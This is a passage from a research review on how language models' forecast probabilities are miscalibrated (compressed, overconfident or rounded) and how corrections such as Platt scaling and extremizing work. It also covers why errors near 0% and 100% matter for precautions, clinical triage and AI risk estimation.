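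Post-training could make models both overconfident and prone to hedging, since the studies that found overconfidence used factual questions and the claim about hedging concerns future events. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same forecasting questions before and after post-training and comparing the calibration slopes.

### Internal and stated probabilities

A model's internal activity might support a better estimate than the one it states. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will turn out to be correct. They compared the probes' predictions with the stated confidence of the Eternis model and two general-purpose GLM models.

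| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 9.3 points | 4.4 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28.7 points | 5.4 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25.5 points | 10.2 points |

If models had good internal estimates and then hedged, their stated confidence would be too close to the middle. The Eternis model's stated confidence was instead nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above 50%. When it stated 93% confidence, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, they were right only 44% of the time.

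The comparison also somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. The Eternis probe was no better than the stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones (both had an AUROC of about 0.76), so a simple correction of the stated numbers might have worked equally well. In a separate test on mathematics problems, such a correction gave one model's stated confidence a slightly lower ECE than the probe's (12.5 points against 14.3). The probe for GLM-4.5-Air, however, ranked answers clearly better than the stated confidence, which is stronger evidence that the model's internal activity contained information missing from its stated numbers.

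The study also gives a reason to distrust models' explanations of why they hedge. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger Eternis model to answer without reasoning first, its confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned. They also removed news articles one at a time from the smaller model's prompts. In 23% of the cases where this moved the forecast by more than five points, the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal random variation. OpenAI's o3 once wrote that it was lowering an estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns, but it might have answered 97% anyway.

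### Round numbers and the ends of the scale

Rounding compresses estimates only if a model also avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose a model answers only in multiples of 5%. If it can answer 0%, it will round a 2% risk down to 0%, which is too extreme. If its lowest answer is 5%, it will report a risk of 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 20.

Models use very few different numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

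However, the models' answers often clustered near the top of the scale, and on these questions they were overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models still clustered near the top. This suggests that they partly produce familiar numbers without adjusting for what the scale means.

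Dai and Wang suggest that how often numbers appear in training text may influence which ones models choose. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because models don't always favour round numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), post-trained models asked to pick a number from a range up to 100 almost never picked multiples of 10, whereas pretrained models picked them about as often as chance would predict. For percentages, models may be imitating people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people often use multiples of five to signal that a number is approximate.

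Models might still avoid 0% and 100% in forecasts, where those answers are rarely justified. Alur and colleagues report that models often answer 95% even when the outcome is certain, but they give examples rather than a count. Some forecasting systems also limit the probabilities they give, such as Murphy's system, which has a 2% minimum.

### Averaging several forecasts

Many forecasting systems average several answers, which can compress the result even when no single answer is compressed. Baron, Mellers and colleagues identified two causes of this in research on human forecasters (*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, 2014).

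One cause is random error near the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 99%, an estimate can be too high by at most one percentage point, but it can be too low by much more. Suppose two forecasters make equal and opposite errors of 2 on the logit scale. One answers 93.1% and the other 99.9%, so their average is 96.5%. Averaging the logits instead gives 99%. Using the median of a large group's estimates also avoids the problem.

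The other cause is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each reaches 90% on independent evidence. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so the combined evidence justifies odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. But the mean, the median and the logit-scale average of their forecasts are all 90%. Both forecasters were right to say 90% given what they knew, and only the combined forecast is too cautious.

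Repeated answers from one model are different, because they usually use the same evidence. If a model reads the same articles ten times and answers 90% each time, the combined estimate should still be 90%. Treating the answers as independent would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. Averaging repeated answers can cancel random errors, but it adds no evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* describes cases in which forecasters share some of their information. The best distance to move their average away from 50% depends on how much they share.

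These effects may explain part of the compression in Alur and colleagues' system. Its agents search the news separately, so each may find evidence that the others miss. The superforecasters' median forecast was also compressed, though less. Random error near the ends of the scale does not distort a median, so unshared evidence or individual caution is a more likely explanation for the superforecasters' compression. Measuring the calibration slope of single runs of the model would help show how much of the system's compression comes from the model itself.

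The pull can also be toward the base rate rather than 50%. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two forecasters each reach 30% on independent evidence. Their combined evidence justifies about 62%, so moving their 30% average further from 50%, toward 0%, would make it worse. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) examined when averages need to be made more extreme. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set.

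Another approach is to ask a model for several estimates in a single answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on problems where probability theory gives an exact answer. Asking models to attach a weight to each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. But replacing a plain average with a weighted average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights seems to have made the estimates themselves worse. It also made the models' answers more sensitive to how a question was framed. The larger error could be in either direction, so it isn't evidence of compression.

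One of Jhang's examples shows how small the effect of averaging can be. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a man who spends his weekends birdwatching both drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. In a separate answer, it gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Their plain average is 2.3%, their weighted average is 1.9%, and averaging their logits gives 1.7%. The plain average is the closest to the middle, as expected for probabilities near zero.

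### Probability words

A model may also express its estimate in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability they associated with 11 expressions, and compared the answers with average human interpretations from 20 earlier studies. The models gave higher numbers than people for both "unlikely" and "likely", by an average of about five points per word (the two numbers add up to about 96 for models and 85 for people). This is an upward shift rather than compression, which would have raised the number for "unlikely" and lowered the one for "likely". The shift may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. Models and people agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

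If models choose words the way they interpret them, a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may think the risk is lower than the model's own estimate. Putting a number into words also loses detail. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then separately asked what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Llama 3 8B's by almost 28, which is worse than always answering 50.

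### Which explanations have the best support

Averaging is the best-supported cause of compression, because the effect follows from simple arithmetic and Baron and colleagues report that averaged human forecasts match reality better after being moved away from the middle. But averaging can't explain compression in a single chatbot answer. The explanations for that have much weaker support, and most of the relevant measurements show a different error. The table ranks the proposed causes of compression by how well the evidence supports them.

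| Proposed cause | Evidence that it causes compression |
|---|---|
| Averaging forecasts | Strong when forecasters have different evidence or make random errors near the ends |
| Rounding and avoiding 0% and 100% | Models use few numbers, but often say 100 on factual questions; no counts for forecasts |
| Hedging learned in post-training | Untested; post-training causes overconfidence on factual questions |
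| Few extreme cases in training data | Indirect evidence only, and it points to overconfidence |
| Stating a different probability from the internal one | The clearest measurement found overconfidence above 50% |
| Different meanings of probability words | Measurements show an upward shift |

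## Correcting forecasts after they are made

If a model's forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, a simple formula can correct them without changing the model. Moving forecasts further from 50% has improved some systems' forecasts and made others' worse, and the tests provide little evidence about forecasts near 0% or 100%.

### Platt scaling and extremizing

Platt scaling uses the same equation as the slope test for compression. It takes the logit of a forecast, multiplies it by a, adds b, and converts the result back to a probability:

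corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(p) + b))

Alur and colleagues use a = √3, which is about 1.73, and b = 0.

| Forecast | Logit | Logit × √3 | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.81 | 98% |
| 97% | 3.48 | 6.02 | 99.8% |

The formula raises the odds to the power a and multiplies them by e^b. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. If a is 1.73 and b is 0, the corrected odds are about 45 to 1, since 9 to the power 1.73 is about 45.

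Platt scaling with a above 1 and b = 0 is a form of extremizing. It leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged and moves every other forecast further from 50%. No forecast crosses 50%, so a forecast on the wrong side gets worse. For example, a forecast of 40% might become 33% for an event that then happens. With a below 1, forecasts shrink toward 50%, and at a = 0.5 a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. Any positive a keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

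A common way to extremize a group's forecasts is to average their logits and multiply the average by a fixed number. Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling with b = 0, applied to the combined forecast. They got a slightly better Brier score by averaging the probabilities first and then extremizing the result (0.1076 against 0.1085).

Analysts can fit a and b to past forecasts with known outcomes, or choose fixed values in advance. Alur and colleagues used a multiplier of √3, taken from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden. Fitting the multiplier to the benchmark they reported results on could have made their system look better than it was.

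### Isotonic regression and source offsets

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the correction except that a higher forecast never receives a lower corrected value. It sorts the past forecasts, groups neighbouring ones into steps, and replaces each forecast with the share of events in its step that happened. Fitting many steps takes more data than fitting a curve with two parameters.

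Alur and colleagues compared the two methods on ForecastBench, where their uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. When they fitted each correction to all the questions except the one being scored, isotonic regression reached 0.1097 and Platt scaling 0.1071. When they fitted the corrections to a different benchmark, both still helped, with isotonic regression scoring 0.1134 and Platt scaling 0.1104, but the fixed √3 did better than either of these.

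Murphy adds a separate offset for each source of questions:

logit(corrected p) = a × logit(p) + b + δₛ

Here δₛ is the offset for source s, and a penalty during fitting keeps the offsets small unless the data clearly support larger ones. Murphy reports that the forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket and underconfident on DBnomics, a source of economic and other data series. But an offset only shifts a source's forecasts up or down. Stretching one source's forecasts while shrinking another's would require a separate slope for each source.

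In preliminary tests on the model Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling added 1.48 points on Murphy's 100-point accuracy index without market prices in the input and 0.72 with them. With source offsets, the gains were 1.80 and 0.98. The gains were probably smaller with market prices because the prices were already informative, which left less to correct.

### Where corrections helped

Alur and colleagues have had the clearest success with stretching forecasts away from 50%. Multiplying their system's logits by √3 improved its Brier score on ForecastBench by about 6%. They found that rewording the prompts did little to reduce hedging.

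The correction also moved the system ahead of the superforecasters. Its uncorrected average was slightly worse than their median forecast, which scored 0.1110. Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should correct both, since stretching also improves the superforecasters' forecasts. Their system stayed ahead even when they gave those forecasts the multiplier that improved them most.

Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in its tournaments in the first half of 2025, by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Platt scaling shrinks forecasts toward 50% when the fitted slope is below 1, so the improvement doesn't establish that the bots were too cautious.

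The same caution applies to a larger set of gains. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) fitted corrections to Metaculus and Polymarket questions that closed between April and July 2025, then tested the corrections on 1,614 later questions from the same platforms and 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows Brier scores before and after Platt scaling.

| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
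|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 → 0.129 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 → 0.139 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 → 0.142 | 0.238 → 0.251 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 → 0.151 | 0.258 → 0.258 |

The gains in the middle column are not evidence for stretching, because Dai and colleagues describe the original forecasts as overconfident and the correction probably made many of them more moderate. They don't report the fitted slopes, which couldn't be compared with √3 anyway because their formula multiplies the probability instead of its logit.

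Much of the improvement may have come from lowering the forecasts in general. In the Metaculus and Polymarket test, 83% of the questions resolved "no", so answering 17% every time would have scored 0.141, better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts. Claude's corrected score of 0.129 is better than the constant answer's, which means its forecasts contained useful information about individual questions. Qwen3-8B's corrected score of 0.151 is worse than the constant answer's.

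This could also explain the failure on Kalshi. In Nel's sample of Kalshi questions, 40% resolved "yes". If the proportion was similar here, a correction fitted to mostly "no" outcomes would have made the forecasts too low. Whatever the reason, Qwen3-32B's average gap between stated probability and observed frequency rose from 9.7 to 14.8 percentage points.

Platt scaling can also fail to help on familiar question sources if the forecasts are already fairly well calibrated. Dai and colleagues tried it on Future-as-a-label-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions. On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.137 to 0.138.

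### Where stretching made forecasts worse

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the √3 rule to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench rounds between May and July 2026. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the rule did not repeat its earlier success, even though one of its original proponents was testing it on the same benchmark.

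One likely reason is that the new test stretched single forecasts, while the earlier one stretched averages of ten. Averages can need more stretching when each run finds different evidence. The average of ten GPT-5.1 runs scored 0.1417 unstretched, and stretching that average by √3 would be a closer comparison. The prompt told GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should, if anything, have made its forecasts more cautious and stretching more useful. The model and the dates of the questions also changed, so the two studies are not enough to establish which difference mattered.

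Stretching also made some related forecasts less consistent. Yuan and colleagues asked for the probability of each event and, separately, of its opposite. These should add up to 100%, but the squared error in the total rose by 61% after stretching. For example, if a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, stretching raises the total from 120% to 134%.

Stretching can make consistent forecasts inconsistent when a question has three or more possible outcomes. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to only 77%. Still, the error on questions with several outcomes fell by about 5% in this study, probably because the original probabilities often added up to more than 100%.

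Some models need the opposite correction. *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), an anonymous workshop submission, tested six open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 483 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.45, all worse than answering 50% every time. The study corrected each forecast with a weighted average:

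corrected p = (1 − λ) × p + λ × 0.5

The best values of λ were between 0.66 and 0.97. At 0.97, a forecast of 99% becomes 51.5%, so the correction discards nearly all of the model's forecast. The corrected Brier scores were around 0.20 to 0.25, at best a modest improvement on always answering 50%.

The study calculated these models' probabilities from how likely each model was to answer "yes" rather than "no", instead of having the models state them. This method may have made the overconfidence worse. Dai and colleagues tried a similar method with Llama 3.3 70B and got a Brier score of 0.265, compared with 0.157 when the model stated a probability.

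The right correction therefore depends on the model, the source and date of the questions, and how the system produces its probabilities. A fixed multiplier such as √3 is risky unless someone has checked it on recent forecasts of the same kind. A fitted correction is safer because it can move forecasts toward the middle as well as away from it, but the Kalshi results show that it can still fail on a new source.

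### Extrapolating to rare events

Corrections are least reliable for very small and very large probabilities. Most of the forecasts used to fit a curve are usually nearer the middle, and the formula extends the pattern there to the extremes. A model's forecasts might be too cautious at 70% but accurate at 1%. The table shows how different slopes change a forecast of 1% when b = 0.

| Slope a | Corrected forecast | Roughly |
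|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 1 in 26 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| √3 | 0.035% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 2.27 | 0.003% | 1 in 34,000 |

If a forecast of 1% was already right, applying the √3 rule understates the risk by a factor of nearly 30. This mistake would barely change the average Brier score, because it adds less than 0.0001 to the expected penalty on each such forecast.

The last two slopes in the table come from Alur and colleagues' work. The best multiplier for their system on ForecastBench was 2.27, but fitting the correction gave a Brier score of 0.1071, only slightly better than the 0.1076 from using √3. A 70% forecast becomes 87% with a multiplier of 2.27 and 81% with √3, but the two corrected values for a 1% forecast differ by a factor of 12. Because the two slopes score almost the same on ForecastBench, the benchmark is a poor guide to which one to use for a rare disaster.

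Other corrections fail differently at the ends:

- Isotonic regression gives exactly 0% to the lowest group of forecasts if none of those events happened, even if the group contains only 40 events.
- The weighted average with λ = 0.74, the best value for Llama 3.1 8B, cannot produce a forecast below 37%.
- Dai and colleagues' version of Platt scaling almost erases the difference between 0.1% and 1%, because it works on the probability and not its logit. If it multiplied the probability by 4, for example, the corrected odds for the two forecasts would differ by less than 4%.

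Many bot makers instead limit how extreme a forecast can be. In a Metaculus survey from autumn 2025, 47% of the top 15 bots had such a cap, compared with 29% of the lower half of prize winners. But a cap discards information about rare events. Murphy's system, for example, has a 2% minimum, so applying the √3 rule afterward would give 0.12% whether the model had originally estimated 1.9% or one in a million.

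### Cases with the same forecast

No rescaling formula can separate cases that the model gave the same number. Suppose a model gives a 1% risk to each of 1,000 combinations of medicines, and ten of them are dangerous. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the ten. Stretching them would give all 1,000 combinations a risk of 0.035%, which makes the dangerous ones look even safer. Models often state only a few different numbers, so large groups of identical forecasts are likely.

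Separating such cases requires more information than the forecast. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to read each question and its original forecast, then produce a new forecast. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, while Platt scaling left it unchanged. The small model also improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score on Kalshi from 0.238 to 0.228, while Platt scaling made it worse.

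Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning and its answers to related questions. The Brier score improved from 0.1517 to 0.1375, but only to 0.1476 when they withheld the reasoning, so most of the improvement depended on the reasoning. Both studies used ordinary forecasting questions, so it is uncertain whether these methods would identify the few dangerous cases among many that look equally safe.

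## How errors near zero and one change decisions

Changing a forecast from 1% to 0.01% barely affects its Brier score, but it can determine whether somebody takes a precaution, depending on what the precaution costs and how bad the loss would be.

### The cost-loss threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C whatever happens. So the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

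p > C / L

Meteorologists use this rule to work out what a forecast is worth to different people. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that when the chance of rain is 10%, people should act if protection costs them less than a tenth of the loss. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, notes that preparing for extreme weather is often worthwhile even when its probability is small.

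If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%. The table shows what happens when somebody with this threshold relies on a wrong probability.

| True probability | Stated probability | Decision | Average cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | Takes a needless precaution | 0.9 C |
| 1% | 0.01% | Skips a worthwhile precaution | 9 C |
| 40% | 60% | Takes the precaution, correctly | None |
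| 60% | 40% | Takes the precaution, correctly | None |

One of the two costly mistakes is easier to notice than the other. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compares the costs a user would expect from the forecasts with the costs the user actually pays. In the second row, the user expects an average loss of 0.1 C but suffers 10 C, so the error will eventually show up in the records. In the first row, the user expects to pay C for the precaution and does, so the two figures match even though doing nothing would have cost only 0.1 C on average. The paper therefore checks for low costs as well as a small gap between expected and actual costs.

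Many precautions only reduce a risk. If a precaution prevents half of the expected loss, the threshold doubles, to 0.2% in this example.

### How compression leads to bad decisions

Compression toward 50% leads to too many precautions against rare dangers. With a calibration slope of 1.6, a model estimates a true risk of 0.01% as 0.3%. People who rely on its estimates and mean to take precautions once a risk reaches 1 in 1,000 will take them once the true risk reaches about 1 in 63,000.

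Needless precautions can use up the capacity for useful ones. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 prescriptions a week. A hundred of them carry a 5% risk of serious harm, and the rest carry a risk of 0.01%. With calibrated estimates and a threshold of 0.1%, pharmacists check the hundred dangerous prescriptions and prevent about five injuries a week. If compression pushes the low estimates above the threshold, all 10,000 prescriptions are flagged. Pharmacists who have time for only 200 checks and work in order of arrival then prevent about one injury every eight weeks. They would do much better by starting with the highest estimates, but they can't do that if the alarm shows only whether an estimate exceeds the threshold.

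Compression causes missed precautions and delays when the threshold for acting is above the point toward which the estimates are compressed. Compression toward 50% doesn't cause them when the threshold is below 50%, because it raises the estimates for risks between the threshold and 50% and keeps the estimates for larger risks above 50%. Suppose instead that estimates with the same slope are compressed toward a base rate of 10%, and doctors order an urgent scan at 20%. A patient with a true risk of 25% gets an estimate of 18% and has to wait, as does everyone else with a true risk between 20% and 29%.

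This matters for disasters with a very low base rate. If a model compresses its estimates toward a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it could estimate the risk in an unusually dangerous situation at 0.03% when the true risk is 0.2%. Someone who acts only on risks above 0.1% would then ignore it. So knowing that a model's estimates are compressed is not enough to predict whether they will cause false alarms or missed dangers.

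Compression combined with rounding can also give different risks the same number, and no threshold can then separate them. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) gives an example from the upper end of the scale. The researchers used directly stated probabilities to decide which of the agents' cases to accept, but more than 60% of cases had a value of 1.0 or 0.95. The cutoff for accepting the top half fell inside a large group of ties, so chance partly determined which cases passed. A score for whether the agent had gathered enough evidence avoided this problem, producing 551 distinct values.

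### When compression is harmless

If compression preserves the order of the cases, adjusting the decision threshold removes the harm. In the example with a slope of 1.6, the model's estimate for a true risk of 0.1% is 1.3%. A user who acts at 1.3% therefore makes the same decisions as a user with calibrated estimates who acts at 0.1%. Rescaling the estimates would have the same effect.

Choosing the new threshold is difficult. According to *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), the best rule compares the threshold with how often the event happens after a given forecast. Users rarely know this frequency, so they use the stated probability instead.

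In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a robot simulation to show both the harm from distorted risk estimates and a way to repair them. They trained a small language model to predict what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was not supposed to touch. The robot carried out a push only if the predicted chance of a hazard, such as hitting the object or dropping the cube, was at most 23%. The predictions were accurate at first, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

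Shi and colleagues then trained the model further on comparisons showing which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. This moved much of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulations. In one case, the model predicted a 36.7% chance of a hazard when the true chance was 20.0%. With the old threshold, the robot wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. The average loss per decision was about 3% of the value of a successful push, relative to a training method that used the same comparisons without distorting the probabilities.

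Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% removed this loss. But finding the new threshold required the true hazard rates, and the point of training on comparisons was to avoid measuring them. The training had also distorted the estimates for some pushes more than others, so the robot made worse choices when it had to pick the best of several pushes, and a new threshold can't fix that.

The inflated estimates gave better results than the undistorted ones when the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success, because they acted as an accidental safety margin. This advantage disappeared with more training data. The study covers one small model in one simulated task, and the model's main error was inflated risk rather than compression, but a fixed threshold has the same effect in both cases.

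Compression is most likely to do harm when nobody can adjust the decision threshold to compensate. A patient who reads that a drug has a 2% risk of a fatal side effect will probably take the number literally. A program that multiplies the probability by a sum of money, or combines it with other probabilities, will probably also use it unadjusted.

### Missed illness and false alarms in triage

Emergency departments face a similar choice, because sending more patients for urgent care catches more serious illness but also produces more false alarms. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses than ordinary triage but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These systems are prediction models for hospital staff, not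 chatbots.

The figures come from simple arithmetic, not from observing 10,000 patients:

missed illnesses = (1 − sensitivity) × critically ill patients

false alarms = (1 − specificity) × other patients

Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it doesn't flag. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, Ashour and colleagues typically assumed 5% to 10%. At 5%, 500 of 10,000 patients would be critically ill. The projected benefit would then correspond to a rise in sensitivity of 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points, and the extra false alarms to a fall in specificity of about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

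For a department with 200 visits a day, this means about one to two and a half extra false alarms a day, and one fewer missed illness every one to four days. Combining the ends of the two ranges gives between 1.2 and 10 extra false alarms for each additional illness caught. Even at 10, the extra false alarms are worthwhile if missing a critical illness does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems very likely.

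This calculation assumes that every false alarm does equal harm. An extra alarm may do little harm on a quiet night, but in a full department it can delay care for a seriously ill patient. The burden would also be much greater with some chatbots. If real patients resembled the test cases, the psychiatric chatbots that over-triaged about 40% of those cases when answering in prose would send about 4,000 of every 10,000 patients to more urgent care than they needed.

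The evidence behind the projection is also limited. In four studies of adults, the AI systems had a combined AUROC of 0.874, but this measures only how well they ranked patients. Ashour and colleagues found that many studies reported calibration poorly or did not test the system at other hospitals. They judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies to have a low risk of bias. They present the projections as illustrations, not observed benefits.

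We also learn little about very small risks from the projection. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would accept 999 false alarms to catch one more illness, far more than the ten or fewer considered here.

### Asking more questions before deciding

A triage system can use two risk cutoffs. It sends people above the upper cutoff to emergency care, rules out an emergency for those below the lower one, and asks everyone else more questions before deciding.

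Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 decision models on triage, using 233 written cases and 10,000 real ones. These models give a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing an answer. The best models chose the right triage level in 72.1% of the written cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm in 56.1% of the real ones.

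The models did better at recognising emergencies early. Using a person's basic details, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87. With a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would need further questions. Bontrup concludes that decision models should not replace existing triage systems but could shorten their questionnaires.

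A 5% margin may be too generous for ruling out emergencies. If it meant that one in 20 people whom the system cleared had an emergency, their risk would be 50 times a threshold of 0.1%. Bontrup recommends choosing the margin for each setting, which makes sense because errors are more acceptable in an app that leads to a nurse's call than in one that tells people to go to bed.

When a decision uses two cutoffs, compression often adds time instead of causing a wrong decision, because more estimates fall between the cutoffs. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), answers with a probability below 94% went to a stronger model. About 38% of answers fell below that cutoff, and accuracy was 98.2%. If the probabilities had been compressed with a slope of 1.6, an answer would have needed a true chance of 98.8% to pass the same cutoff. More answers would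 then have gone to the stronger model, and most of the additional ones would not have needed to.

Asking more questions helps only if the missing information would change the decision. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested a decision model with a separate category for conversations in which the need for emergency care depends on facts the patient has not yet given. This category avoids forcing conditional advice into a single level of urgency. Doing so complicated the scoring of prose answers in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test.

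### Language models as estimators in AI risk assessment

Researchers have also used language models to estimate the risks of AI itself. The most detailed example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change these quantities for one scenario, a type of ransomware attack. Language models playing the part of experts produced a large number of estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

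The language models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap widened as the AI capabilities in the scenario increased. This looks like the understatement of grave risks that compression could cause, but without outcome data, nobody can tell whether the experts or the models were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

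Compression could be especially damaging in a model that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, because the errors multiply too. If an attack has five steps, each with a 97% chance of success once the earlier ones succeed, the whole attack has an 86% chance of success. An estimator that gives each step 90% would put that chance at 59%. If an attack instead has three steps, each with a 3% chance of success, an estimator that gives each step 10% overstates the total risk by a factor of 37.

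A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes four checks on the language-model estimator: whether it could tell hard hacking tasks from easy ones, whether its risk estimates rose with AI capability, whether they moved in the right direction when attackers or defences became stronger, and how its trends compared with those of human experts. The first three mainly concern order and direction, so an estimator that put every risk too close to the middle could pass them all.

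*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared estimates with known results. Panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background, estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a hacking benchmark, given other agents' success rates. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the other agents' average. An error of five points is small for a success rate of 40%, but it would make an estimate of a 0.1% risk useless.

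They also compared the panels with human experts, including those in an earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could create working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreement with one panel is weak evidence of accuracy.

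When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, they found a mistake unrelated to caution. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question asked for the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Rewording the question largely removed the gap for GPT-5.1. If the language models in the original study made the same mistake, it may explain some of their lower estimates of total risk. The two studies are not fully independent, since Fritz is an author of both.

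Agreement within a panel was also a poor guide to certainty. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the average difference between experts running on the same model fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between experts running on different models hardly changed, from 4.8 to 4.4. Murray and colleagues also found that language models expressed less uncertainty than humans.

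Hiding uncertainty can reverse a decision about a rare danger. If two equally credible experts put a risk at 0.001% and 1%, the average is about 0.5%, which justifies a precaution that is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1%. If the experts discuss the risk and agree on 0.03%, their estimate no longer justifies the precaution.

None of these studies checked a language model's estimates against the frequency or damage of real AI-assisted attacks. General forecasting tests don't provide that check either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that benchmarks such as ForecastBench have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

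### Whether anyone can verify very small probabilities

Sceptics can object that asking for calibrated estimates of rare catastrophes is pointless because there will never be enough catastrophes to check them, and they are largely right about individual numbers. Even for moderately rare events, a test needs thousands of cases, and for a disaster that could happen only once, there is no series of cases to test against. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their checks cannot provide final proof.

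Refusing to give a number still implies a judgment about the risk. A government that declines a precaution costing a thousandth of the possible loss is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. An explicit estimate at least lets critics find the assumption they disagree with, which is one of the main reasons Murray and colleagues give for publishing theirs.

The decision may also require much less precision than the objection assumes. If the threshold is 0.1% and every credible estimate is between 0.5% and 5%, the precaution is worthwhile whichever estimate is right. The problem is serious when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they often will for risks without a track record.

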